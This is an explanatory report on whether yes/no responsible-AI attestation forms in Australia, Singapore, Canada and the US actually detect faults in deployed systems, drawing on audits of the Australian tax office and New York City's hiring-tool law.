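# Do yes/no responsible-AI attestations detect real problems in deployed systems?

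## What the forms ask and what counts as detecting a problem

A responsible-AI attestation is a signed or submitted statement in which an organisation confirms that its own AI system, or the way it builds and runs that system, meets a stated requirement. Governments ask their departments for them before a system goes into use. Companies use them to approve products internally, or to show customers that someone has looked at the risks. The statement is usually a questionnaire, typically filled in by the team that wants to use the system.

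The UK government's *AI Management Essentials tool*, updated in February 2026, is a self-assessment for organisations. A typical item opens with the statement "We maintain a complete and up-to-date record" of AI systems, but the first question under it is only whether the organisation maintains a record, yes or no. A team with a patchy spreadsheet from two years ago can truthfully answer yes, even though the statement is false for that team.

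Most of these questionnaires are principle-based forms, meaning their questions come from broad principles such as fairness, safety and accountability, and they set no measured threshold for a system to meet. In Australia, the national science agency's data unit and the industry department wrote eight AI ethics principles in 2019. The Australian Government's *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) then matched assurance practices to each principle, "instead of focusing on technical detail", and left the detail to federal, state and territory governments. In the federal form, these practices became questions. For example, the principle that AI should not discriminate unfairly became a question about whether the team has a definition of a fair outcome. Because none of these steps added a numerical threshold, the same form can be used for a chatbot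 and a fraud detector, and neither can fail it by performing badly.

### Three designs

The Australian form began as a pilot that the Digital Transformation Agency, which sets technology policy for the federal government, ran with 21 volunteer agencies between September and November 2024, according to its *About the AI impact assessment tool*. The agency's *Purpose and expected benefits* contains the full text of the pilot form. The form starts with a threshold assessment, in which the team rates nine risks as low, medium or high based on their likelihood and consequence. If every risk is rated low, the project can skip the rest, provided an executive sponsor declares that they have reviewed the recommendation and are "satisfied by the supporting analysis". Otherwise the team works through seven principles and answers most items "yes, no or N/A", with an explanation.

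The Digital Transformation Agency's *Fairness* section has two short questions: whether the team has a clear definition of a fair outcome, and whether it has a way of measuring fairness. Neither question covers the results of that measurement. The *Reliability and safety* section does cover test results, with a question about "any areas of concern in results from testing", but a team that hasn't tested yet can describe its test plan instead.

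The AI impact assessment tool is replacing the pilot form. Agencies have until 15 December 2026 to make it compulsory for the AI uses that federal policy covers, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's introduction to the tool. In the pilot, teams rated risks after counting both existing and planned controls, so a project could get a low rating because of controls it had only planned and never reach the fairness questions. Teams using the new tool rate the risk before counting any new controls. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) also advises teams to consider setting acceptance criteria for tests that are "specific, objective and verifiable". Each agency still chooses the criteria, and the officer who completes the assessment may come from the business area that wants the system.

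Singapore's version, the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, relies more on documents. The Foundation dates the first release to 2022, and the current version also covers generative AI. The framework covers eleven principles and breaks each into outcomes, the processes that should produce them, and the evidence for each process. Under transparency, for example, one process is to design an in-house policy on communicating with consumers, and the evidence is the policy document. The company marks "process checks completed" as yes, no or N/A, and can elaborate in a text box. External auditors are among the framework's intended users, so someone outside the team may eventually ask to see the document.

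Some of the Singaporean items call for technical tests. Under one fairness item for traditional predictive models, the system's owner picks a fairness metric and measures how far error rates differ between groups. For generative AI, the safety items call for benchmarks and red-teaming, in which people try to make the system misbehave. Under another item, companies that buy a model build their own test set and use it to check the vendor's accuracy claim. This item seems the most likely to reveal something the company did not know. But the owner chooses the metric, and people such as the product manager judge whether the scores are acceptable. The tick shows that the check took place, but not how good the scores were.

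An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is a questionnaire or report on the likely effects of an automated or AI system. Canada's federal tool, also called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, converts the answers into a score, and departments must complete it for systems that make or support administrative decisions about clients. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* lists 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points and 41 mitigation questions worth up to 77 in the current version. The risk points add up to a raw impact score, which the tool reduces by 15% only if the team earns at least 80% of the mitigation points. The final score, as a percentage, places the system in one of four impact levels. Level I covers scores up to 25%, and Level II covers 26% to 50%.

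Suppose two departments each have a system with a raw score of 48. The Secretariat does not say what total the percentage is based on, so this example uses the maximum of 169.

| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Raw impact score | 48 | 48 |
| Mitigation score, out of 77 | 61 (79.2%) | 62 (80.5%) |
| Deduction | none | 7.2 |
| Final score | 48 | 40.8 |
| Share of 169 | 28.4% | 24.1% |
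| Impact level | II | I |

The two differ by one mitigation point, which puts one at Level I and the other at Level II. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, at least one expert must review a Level II system before launch, while a Level I system needs no review.

Under the tool's rules, a team that does not know an answer should also select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious on mitigation questions, where the team gets no credit, but on risk questions it makes the system look safer. A few risk questions partly address this by letting teams answer "unsure" and asking them why. Under Australia's new guidance, by contrast, teams should choose the higher risk rating when in doubt.

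Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* is a completed form for a model that sorts a backlog of employment insurance claims awaiting recalculation. The model predicts whether each claimant's benefit rate will rise, fall or stay the same, so that staff can close the claims where nothing would change. The system scored 30 for raw impact and 29 for mitigation, which put it at Level I. The department used an older version of the tool, and the Secretariat has repeatedly revised the questions and scoring since 2019 (World Privacy Forum, *AI Governance on the Ground*, 2024), so these points do not match today's.

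Two of those mitigation points came from a "yes" to having documented processes for testing datasets against bias. The only figure for the model's performance, that it identifies no-change claims accurately "at a rate of 90%", is in a text box that carries no points. With the other answers unchanged, a rate of 60% would have produced the same score. The figure could mean either that the model finds 90% of the claims where nothing changes or that 90% of the claims it labels "no change" are correctly labelled. A claimant could use only the second to judge how likely a file is to be wrongly closed. The department names wrongly closing a file as the worst case and describes random manual spot checks to catch it, but gives no rate for it. The same paragraph about reducing the backlog fills six boxes, including the one meant to explain why the effect on people's rights would be small.

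### Process claims and behaviour claims

The insurance form mixes process claims, which describe what the organisation did (such as "we tested for bias"), with behaviour claims, which describe what the system does (such as "error rates differ by less than two points between groups"). A process claim can be true even if the system is broken, whereas anyone with the right data can disprove a false behaviour claim.

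Most items on all three forms are process claims. In the Canadian wording, set out in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), the mitigation sections ask whether the team has documented processes to test for bias, whether it has "undertaken mitigations" in model testing, and whether it monitors for changes in performance. The Australian question about having a way to measure fairness is of the same type. Many items do not require the process to have happened yet. At the design stage the Canadian form asks "will you" where the later version asks "have you", and the Australian pilot accepted a trial that the team was still planning to run.

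Some items on the Canadian form come close to covering the system's behaviour. The team states whether it has assessed performance for clients of different ages, races, languages and so on (a process claim), and then whether it identified differences. The second answer depends on how the system behaves, but only loosely, because "yes" covers a gap of half a percentage point as well as a gap of twenty, and "no" might mean equal performance or a test too small to detect the gap. In the next item, the team itself judges whether the difference is justified. Other behaviour claims are about record-keeping, such as whether the audit trail shows which version of the system was used for each decision. A reviewer could check this in the log, but it has little to do with whether the decisions are right.

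Process claims can still be useful. A team with no monitoring is unlikely to notice when its model degrades, so an honest "no" on that item is informative. But a "yes" doesn't justify a conclusion about the system on its own, because the form provides no evidence that teams with the process have fewer faults.

Here, an assessment detects a problem when it reveals a real fault in the system that the organisation did not already know about. Recording a known weakness is disclosure, which has value but does not count as detection. The opposite of detection is false reassurance, when a system with a serious fault gets a satisfactory answer on the form.

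A questionnaire can detect problems only through the people who answer, review or read it. Someone answering a question may run a test that nobody had planned, a reviewer may notice that an explanation does not hold up, or a member of the public may recognize that a published answer is wrong. Canada's design allows all three, but its peer reviewers check the answers and supporting documents "without necessarily replicating the outputs". The guide says they should have access to the model where possible. A reviewer who relies only on the documents will more easily notice that a bias test is missing than that it was run badly.

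### Environmental and privacy assessments as a comparison

The AI forms are new, but older instruments with a similar structure, such as the environmental impact assessment (EIA), have a longer record. An EIA is a study of the likely environmental effects of a project, such as a dam or motorway, made before the project is approved. The United States has required EIAs for major federal actions since 1970, under the National Environmental Policy Act, and most countries now have some version. As with the AI forms, the party that wants the project typically writes the assessment or pays for it before approval, and the approving body then relies on it. After half a century of finished projects, researchers can compare the predictions in EIAs with what happened.

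A privacy impact assessment (PIA) is a study of a system's risks to privacy. EU data protection law requires its own version, the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), when an organisation plans to process personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. PIAs are closer to this report's subject than EIAs because they deal with software and data, sometimes for the same systems that the AI forms cover. Both the Australian pilot and the Canadian tool include a question about whether the team has done a PIA, which reduces the whole study to a yes/no answer. The insurance project got one point for answering "yes".

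The comparison is weak in several places. A dam changes little once built, so one assessment can describe it for decades. A model may change a few months after approval because the team retrains it or a supplier updates it, and the form then describes a system no longer in use. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* calls for a new and updated AIA after significant modifications, and the Digital Transformation Agency requires agencies to revalidate an assessment after a material change. These rules work only if someone notices the change and decides it is big enough to count.

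The AI forms also have an advantage over EIAs, because a team can run a model on last year's cases in an afternoon, whereas nobody can try out a dam before building it. Some EIAs fail because they predict wrongly, and a form that required test results could avoid such failures. But an EIA is a long study, often open to public comment, and a yes/no form is much less detailed. Evidence that EIAs miss faults or change little would therefore count against the forms too, while evidence that EIAs work would be weaker support for the forms.

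### Four questions to ask of any form

Studies of these instruments measure quite different things under the name of effectiveness, so it helps to put the same four questions to each of them:

1. Was the form completed?
2. Were the answers true?
3. Did it reveal something unknown?
4. Did anything change as a result?

Researchers on impact assessment distinguish procedural from substantive effectiveness. An assessment is procedurally effective if it was carried out as the rules require, which covers the first question and, where the rules demand accuracy, the second. It is substantively effective if it changed a decision, a design or an outcome, which is the fourth question. Neither term covers the third question, which is about detection.

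The last two questions can have different answers. A form may reveal a fault that nobody fixes, or it may lead to a fix without revealing anything, as when engineers who have known about a problem for months use the assessment to get the money to deal with it. Such a fix is a real benefit of the form, but it isn't evidence that the form finds problems, even though a study that counts only design changes would record it as a success.

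The published document answers the first question for the Canadian insurance model. An outsider could begin to answer the second by asking the department for its documented process for testing datasets for bias. The document helps little with the third and fourth, because none of its answers gives the result of a bias test.

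## Theory: how much a "yes" can tell an outsider

The "yes" about bias testing on the Canadian insurance form is useful to an outsider only if teams with faulty systems give that answer less often than teams with sound ones. The arithmetic doctors use to interpret a screening test also applies to these forms.

### The form as a diagnostic test

Treat a "no" on the form as the alarm. The form's sensitivity is the share of faulty systems that get a "no", and its specificity is the share of sound systems that get a "yes". Bayes' rule combines these rates with the base rate, which is the share of all systems that are faulty, to give the chance that a system with a "yes" is faulty:

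P(fault given "yes") = P("yes" given fault) × P(fault) ÷ P("yes")

Here P("yes") is the share of all systems, faulty or sound, that get a "yes".

In this invented example, 300 of 1,000 systems have a serious fault. Teams tick "yes, we tested for fairness" for 90% of the faulty systems and 95% of the sound ones, so the form has a sensitivity of 10% and a specificity of 95%. For comparison, a real test run on all 1,000 systems catches 80% of the faulty ones and passes 90% of the sound ones.

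| Result | Faulty systems | Sound systems | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" on the form | 270 | 665 | 28.9% |
| "No" on the form | 30 | 35 | 46.2% |
| Passes the real test | 60 | 630 | 8.7% |
| Fails the real test | 240 | 70 | 77.4% |

Before anyone reads the form, a system has a 30% chance of having a serious fault. A "yes" lowers that chance only to about 29%, while a pass on the real test lowers it to about 9%. A "no" raises it to about 46%, but only 65 of the 1,000 systems get one, and 270 of the 300 faulty systems wrongly get a "yes". The real test also fails 70 sound systems, which someone then has to investigate.

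A "yes" is weak evidence because teams tick it for 90% of faulty systems, almost as often as for sound ones (95%). It would be as reassuring as a pass on the real test only if teams ticked "yes" for about 21% of the faulty systems.

Adding questions to a form helps less when one team answers them all, as is usually the case, because the team has the same knowledge and the same reasons for wanting approval each time. If a form had twenty questions with these same rates, and the answers were independent among faulty systems and among sound ones, twenty "yes" answers would lower the chance of a fault to about 13%. But if a team that ticks one box always ticks the rest, the other nineteen answers add nothing.

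### Why faulty and sound systems can get the same answer

The person filling in the form may not know about a fault in the system. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 empirical studies of people who work on AI in companies. They found that awareness of responsible AI had grown, but practitioners often still lacked the expertise, training and organisational support to do the work well. A team that bought its system may also lack access to the vendor's training data and test logs. Such a team might tick "yes" in good faith based on the vendor's marketing material.

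Teams also gain from saying "yes" when it helps get a project approved. Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that are free to send and that the receiver cannot check. *The Confidence Game* (2026) summarises Crawford and Sobel's classic 1982 result that the receiver learns less from such messages as the two sides' interests move further apart, and eventually learns nothing. A team and its reviewer share some interests, since neither wants a public failure, so the theory does not make every "yes" worthless. In later versions of the theory, a sender who deals with the same receiver repeatedly may be more honest to build credibility. For a team that submits forms every year, this would work only if the reviewer eventually found out which answers were wrong.

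A team can also mislead without lying. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), a position paper on the documents developers publish about their models, acknowledges that developers have incentives to "present their systems in a favorable light" and may disclose selectively. On a yes/no form, a team can count its weakest test as fairness testing and answer "yes".

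Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a similar incentive mathematically. A customer will buy a vendor's system only if it meets a minimum level of auditability, meaning how easily others can check it. The vendor decides separately how much to spend on reducing harm. It pays a penalty only when someone has evidence of harm, so its expected penalty depends on both the chance of harm and the chance of evidence. The customer can monitor the system after buying it, but has less reason to do so if changing vendors is expensive, because evidence is of little use to a customer who can't leave. When monitoring is weak, the vendor meets only the minimum for auditability and spends too little on reducing harm, which Burnat and Davidson call proxy compliance.

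In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, a system has a 60% chance of causing harm if the vendor does nothing. With high switching costs and no independent audits, the vendor reduces this to 37%. Lower switching costs bring it down to 27%, and adding strong independent audit rights brings it to zero. The vendor meets the same auditability requirement in all three cases, so anyone who checked only that requirement could not tell a 37% chance of harm from none. The percentages are illustrative, not estimates for real vendors. The example is useful because it shows how a vendor in this model can meet the requirement without lying and still neglect the harm.

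An honest, well-informed team may still tick "yes" for a faulty system if the process it describes missed the fault. For example, a team might compare error rates for men and women, find no gap and tick "yes", while its model wrongly rejects people who have recently moved house. The team's answer would be true, so a penalty for lying would not change it.

### Symbolic compliance

*An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021) explains that these problems could affect a whole industry. It considers laws that would require private companies to carry out these assessments. Such laws aim to make developers think about harm early, when changes are easy to make, and to create records that courts and regulators can use later. Both aims depend on the companies' cooperation, because only they have the necessary information.

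Selbst draws on Lauren Edelman's research on how US employers responded to anti-discrimination law. The law was vague about what employers had to do, so they developed their own signs of compliance, such as diversity officers and training. These often had little substance, yet judges came to treat them as evidence that an employer was obeying the law. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, because the companies that have to follow a rule end up shaping what it means. The result is symbolic compliance, in which an organisation adopts the visible forms of compliance without changing its underlying practice.

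All of this can happen in good faith. Companies tend to translate a legal goal into terms they already use, such as cost and risk, which Selbst discusses as managerialism. The employers Edelman describes talked more about diversity than discrimination because they could more easily make a business case for diversity. On an AI form, a question about unfair treatment could become one about the risk of a lawsuit, which a legal department can answer without running the model. Selbst sees an early version of this pattern in corporate AI ethics, where ethics staff came under pressure to adopt only practices that would not hurt profits.

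Yes/no questions add to the problem. Suppose the developers of a hiring model answer that they use personal data and that all of it comes from one source. Selbst points out that a regulator would still not know whether the personal data made the results more or less discriminatory, or whether the team had a second source to choose from. An open question about why the team chose its data could reveal a problem the form's designers never thought of. One of Selbst's examples is a satirical paper by Os Keyes, Jevan Hutson and Meredith Durbin, in which an algorithm that selects elderly people to be made into food passes checks for fairness, accountability and transparency.

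The argument relies heavily on what happened in employment and privacy law, and AI forms may turn out differently. Selbst also leaves government AIAs for a separate analysis, although agencies too may reinterpret a rule to suit their main mission. Selbst still sees some use for AIAs, because some companies do more than the law requires and their competitors may copy them. Regulators can also learn from the records even if many companies comply badly. To limit symbolic compliance, Selbst recommends that the law set minimum standards for outcomes, because companies have the most room to reinterpret a vague requirement. Principle-based forms leave companies that room. The drawback of minimum standards is that companies may then treat the minimum as the goal.

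### How recorded impacts drift from harms

A company could complete a detailed assessment in good faith and still overlook the people its system hurts if it manages only what the assessment measures. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021) that the "impacts" in an assessment are stand-ins for harms, in a form that institutions can measure and act on. An environmental impact assessment, for instance, may estimate the level of a pollutant in a river, while the harm is that people downstream fall ill. *Assembling Accountability*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, gives the example of a hiring algorithm, where the impact might be different error rates for men and women and the harm is unfair exclusion from a job.

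An assessment can lead to change even if it describes harm poorly. Metcalf and colleagues give the example of a 2018 human rights assessment of Facebook's role in Myanmar by the consulting firm Business for Social Responsibility. It recorded impacts on rights such as security and privacy, including the possibility that accounts inciting violence would stay online. It did not mention the refugee crisis in which 650,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh, though critics accused Facebook of contributing to it. Still, the assessment and public pressure together led Facebook to remove accounts linked to the Myanmar military.

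Their other example is a tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used to screen reports of child abuse. The tool predicted whether someone would report a child again, and whether the authorities would place the child in foster care. Both are responses to suspected abuse rather than the abuse itself. The tool could therefore score well against agency records while missing children whose abuse nobody had reported.

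A system can also do harm while working as its designers intended. Facial recognition may discourage people from going to a protest even if every match is correct, and an accurate answer about error rates would not reveal this. The real test in the invented example has the same limit, because the 9% covers only the kinds of fault that the test's designers decided to count as serious.

Judging whether an assessment caught the relevant harms requires knowing what those harms are, which is what the assessment was supposed to find out. Metcalf and colleagues call this problem the assessor's regress. They think it can be resolved only if an outside body has the power to demand changes and if technical experts and affected communities help decide what counts. When an organisation judges its own assessment, the exercise can become a checkbox confirming only that an assessment took place. Metcalf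 and colleagues also cite Canadian critics of the federal tool, who consider a scored yes/no questionnaire "a particularly shallow form of accountability".

The Myanmar and Allegheny cases show that impacts and harms can differ, but not how often they do. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (Watkins, Moss and colleagues, 2021), by the same five authors, acknowledges a wider lack of empirical evidence on whether AIAs will work at all.

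### The case for the forms

A form can reduce faults even if its answers carry almost no information. A question about fairness may lead a team to run a test it hadn't planned, or to drop a data source before building a product around it. Selbst criticises Canada's closed questions but accepts that they may get designers to think about problems early. Metcalf and colleagues also consider self-study better than no study.

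The effect could be large. Suppose that in the invented example the form leads teams to find and fix a third of the serious faults before launch. The base rate falls from 30% to 20%, and a "yes" then lowers the probability of a serious fault to about 19%. The fixes account for 10 percentage points of the total drop, and the answer for about 1. An outsider would have good reason to trust a system more because its team went through the process, almost regardless of its answers.

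Whether teams respond this way may depend on what they think the form is for. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a workshop where practitioners engaged seriously with legal requirements they saw as a way to understand and improve their own system, but treated requirements superficially when they thought they served outside checking. If this holds beyond one workshop, using attestations to reassure outsiders could weaken the prompting that makes the form worthwhile.

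A signature can also make the signer liable for a false "yes", where a law or contract penalises false statements. Suppose fear of a penalty cut the share of faulty systems that get a "yes" from 90% to 60%, while the base rate of faults stayed at 30% and the answers for sound systems didn't change. A system with a "yes" would then have a 21% chance of being faulty, and a system with a "no" would have a 77% chance. The form would be a meaningfully better test, but a "yes" would still be much weaker evidence than a pass on the real test.

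Written answers may also matter years later. Someone who sues over a discriminatory hiring model may need to show that the employer could have used a less discriminatory one. Selbst argues that this is hard to do without records of which alternatives the employer considered and why it rejected them. Metcalf and colleagues note, in discussing a proposed US law on AIAs, that courts could obtain such documents in civil or criminal proceedings. A bare "yes" gives a court less information than an explanation, but it does record what the organisation said at the time.

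This argument is limited because a signature creates liability for a false statement, not for a faulty system. A team that ran a poor test can truthfully tick "yes", and if the question is vague, even a lie is hard to prove. The threat of liability could also discourage teams from looking for problems they would have to report. In Burnat and Davidson's model, liability for the harm itself gives vendors a reason to reduce it even when evidence about their conduct is scarce.

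A "no" is the most informative answer on the form. In the original example, it raises the chance of a fault by 16 percentage points. It also gives a reviewer somewhere to start and makes it harder for the organisation to claim later that nobody knew. It usually discloses a problem rather than detecting one, but the outsider still learns something new.

A missing answer can also be informative if the form requires proof. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) describes the theory of verifiable disclosure developed by the economists Grossman and Milgrom. In this theory, when companies can prove the quality of their products, customers assume the worst about those that stay silent, so companies have a strong reason to disclose. A form that required error rates and the data behind them could work the same way, because a blank box would look suspicious. With a yes/no question, a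 team with a poor test can avoid suspicion by giving the same answer as everyone else.

### Evidence that would support each side

Sceptics would be right about the answers if independent testers measured a set of systems and found that faulty and sound ones had "yes" on their forms at nearly the same rate. Evidence of symbolic compliance would be that organisations' forms kept improving over several years while the measured performance of their systems stayed the same. To test the argument about drift, researchers could ask affected people what harm they had suffered and check how much of it the form's headings covered.

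The case for prompting requires comparing teams that fill in the form with teams that do not. Relying on volunteers would be misleading, since careful teams may be more willing to volunteer. Researchers would have to assign the form at random and then measure all the systems, much as economists used random assignment to study environmental auditors in Gujarat, India. Such evidence is rare in this field. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two included controlled experiments.

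The best time to test the liability argument would be when a regulator starts penalising false answers. A rise in "no" answers would support the argument only if it came mainly from faulty systems, because nervous teams with sound systems might also start answering "no". Dated test records could show whether answering a question led a team to discover a fault, which would count as full detection. Deterrence is harder to observe, because a team that abandons a bad project to avoid the questions never submits a form.

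## Compliance counts: whether the forms are completed at all

A form can't help detect problems if nobody fills it in. Auditors, journalists and academics have counted completed forms for several kinds of AI paperwork. They calculate a form's coverage by dividing the number of completed forms by the number of systems that needed one. Completed forms are usually easy to count, but it is harder to find out how many systems needed one, because the organisation that uses a system often decides for itself whether the system needs a form.

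Low coverage also limits the good a form can do. In the invented example of 1,000 systems, suppose the form leads teams that fill it in to fix a third of their serious faults. If every team filled it in, they would fix 100 of the 300 faults. If only 26% of teams did, and their systems were no better or worse than the rest, they would fix 26 and leave 274.

### The Australian tax office

The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) examined how the Australian Taxation Office manages AI. It found that the tax office had 43 models of its own in production on 14 May 2024 and had completed data ethics assessments for 11 of them (26%) by August.

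The assessment is a form that begins with a threshold assessment, which determines whether a project needs the full version. In the full version, staff evaluate the project against six principles covering matters such as privacy, transparency and human supervision, then identify the ethical risks and ways to reduce them. One question is whether "all aspects of this activity" are lawful. Since January 2022 the tax office has required an assessment for every new data activity and for any existing one that changes significantly.

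The 74% is not the share of models that broke this rule, because about half of them were older than the rule. The share without an assessment depends on which models one counts:

| Models counted | Total | With an assessment | Share without |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models in production | 43 | 11 | 74% |
| Models introduced after January 2022 | 22 | 10 | 55% |
| The same 22, plus two older models that the tax office says changed significantly | 24 | 10 | 58% |

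The ANAO did not accept that only two of the 21 older models had changed significantly. The tax office told the auditors that an update counts only if it could affect the ethical risks, but its own guidance says a significant change includes "changes or updates to the data, model or model suite". If all the older models had changed in this broader sense, the share in breach would be 74%.

Also, only two assessments covered the 11 assessed models, so at least one form covered six or more models. Counting models instead of forms makes the effort look larger.

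The auditors then examined the 14 models that the tax office had deployed since July 2023. Ten of these had a data ethics assessment, which implies that none of the eight models introduced between January 2022 and mid-2023 had one. Coverage had improved, but the tax office could not show that it had assessed bias and fairness during development for any of the 14 models, including the ten with completed forms. It also had no evidence of performance benchmarks for deployment or of regular monitoring afterwards. Staff may have run these checks without recording them, but they were able to complete the ethics form without leaving evidence of a bias test.

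Some of the signatures were also unreliable. Staff had signed quality checklists confirming that all 33 design documents for the 14 models were "reviewed and accepted" before the models went live, but the ANAO found no evidence of approval for 15 of them. The tax office said it finalises these documents when it delivers a model and may record updates elsewhere, so some approvals may exist in another file. Still, this was a simple claim about the office's own process, and its records did not support it for nearly half the documents.

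In another case, the tax office went two years without reviewing the attestations it received. It develops its models on a cloud platform, and the cloud provider regularly sends it reports attesting that the provider's security controls are sufficient and listing any exceptions. A count of filings would have rated the provider fully compliant during those two years.

The audit also covers a group of models for work-related expenses, which the tax office uses to find deductions that people should not have claimed. The first model went live around August 2021. About 11 months later, the tax office completed a privacy threshold assessment and concluded that the project did not need a full privacy impact assessment because it involved business-as-usual processes. In December 2023 and again in February 2024, the data ethics team asked the data scientists for an update on a separate ethics form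 for models, but got no reply. The tax office completed the data ethics assessment in December 2024, more than three years after the first model went live and while the audit was still under way. It concluded that the law permitted the models, although it had not sought legal advice.

The tax office examined two possible biases in the model that picks out risky claims. Men were overrepresented in the resulting audits, which the office attributed to men claiming larger deductions. The office also checked whether the model was more likely to select people who prepared their own tax returns than people who used an agent, but did not explicitly conclude whether this was a problem. Answering "yes" to a question about bias testing would not have shown that the second check was left unresolved.

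The ANAO examined records but did not test the models. The Auditor-General wrote that the ANAO was still developing the skills for more technical audits. The findings are good evidence that forms were missing and some signatures were unsupported, but they do not show that any of the 43 models was faulty. There is also little sign that the forms had revealed faults. The tax office set up a panel in November 2021 to deal with difficult data ethics issues, but it had not met by April 2024. Perhaps no assessment had raised a serious problem, or nobody had passed one on.

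### New York's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, post the results and tell candidates about the tool. This is more than an attestation, but employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, so it is a useful case for studying what happens when organisations can exempt themselves.

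For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students posed as job seekers in the autumn of 2023 and spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The rates were similar among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, with 14 reports and 12 notices. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants.

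The data cannot show that 95% of the employers were breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies could use the same software to rank applicants, and only one might need an audit, depending on how much weight each gives the ranking, which outsiders cannot see.

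The researchers use the term null compliance for cases where an outsider finds no sign of compliance but cannot call this a violation, because only the employer knows whether the law applies. They list seven possible explanations for a missing report or notice. Only some are violations, and an outsider cannot tell them apart. The employer may not use such a tool, may not have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool falls outside it. It may still be looking for an auditor, or it may have paid for an audit and kept the results private. It may also have sent its notice by email or put its documents somewhere that applicants are unlikely to look.

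The researchers emailed employers, but the replies did not settle the matter. Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. This could count as a success for the law, since the company may have avoided a biased tool, but in the students' count it looks the same as a company that ignored the law.

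Nearly all the audits that employers did post had good results. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. US employment regulators have long used the rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and deserves a closer look. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the posted reports were below 0.8.

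The tools may have been that good, but the researchers think this unlikely. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had removed its report before the students began their search, and an archived copy contains ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

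Employers have a motive to hide a bad result. Local Law 144 does not set a minimum ratio, so a company can post a very low one and still comply, but federal regulators or rejected applicants could then use the report against it. The maximum fine for not posting is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a year. A discrimination case can cost much more, so a lawyer might reasonably advise the company not to post the result.

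Selective posting on this scale could make a bad market look excellent. Suppose that half of 100 audited tools fall below 0.8. If employers post 40 of the 50 good reports and only one of the 50 bad ones, the public sees 41 reports and a failure rate of about 2%.

Exclusions may also have raised the figures. The city's rules allow auditors to leave out a racial or ethnic group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because ratios for very small groups are unreliable. The posted reports omitted 20% of their impact ratios under this rule, and most of those were for Indigenous groups.

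### Two reviews of the same companies

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how well the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The department had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

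According to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the 17 potential violations involved the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. One company may account for several potential violations, so they do not mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. They also concern the law's requirements rather than bias in the tools. Even so, the gap between one and 17 shows how much a compliance rate depends on who does the checking. State auditors found that the city had not used its official workbook for these reviews or its technology office, which could have helped.

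The 32 companies came from lists, compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had already posted an audit. They were therefore among the companies making the most visible effort to comply. Neither review covered the thousands of employers that posted nothing.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find these other employers, but complaints rarely reached it. When state auditors called the city's 311 helpline to report a problem with a hiring tool, staff misdirected 75% of the test calls and told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. The low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence of compliance, although the department, in its response, cited a lack of evidence of widespread violations.

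The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to look systematically for unreported violations, or to investigate all the potential violations the auditors had found. Its approach may have changed since then. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November note to the law firm's clients, describes a new commissioner, a larger budget and staff, and an early focus on practices that include algorithmic decision-making.

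The city has a similar problem with its own AI. In a 2026 follow-up to an earlier audit, the Comptroller found that the city still had no complete inventory of the AI tools its agencies use, as Route Fifty reported in *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city relies on agencies to report their own tools, and some of its risk assessments are voluntary. The city pointed out that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools, which is progress, but nobody can say what share of the tools that covers without knowing how many exist.

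### Exemptions in the US federal inventories

US federal agencies must publish inventories of their AI, so outsiders can see some exemptions of the kind that remain hidden in New York. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), directed agencies to follow minimum risk management practices for "high-impact" AI. These include testing before deployment, impact assessments, human oversight, continuous monitoring and a way to appeal, according to the National Law Review. A use is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including many in law enforcement, but agency officials can decide that a particular use is not.

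Officials at the Department of Homeland Security have used this power often, exempting nearly as many uses as they kept under the stricter rules. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that the inventory the department published in January 2026 listed 51 active uses as high-impact and 108 as not high-impact. Another 46 were uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact but that officials had "determined not high-impact".

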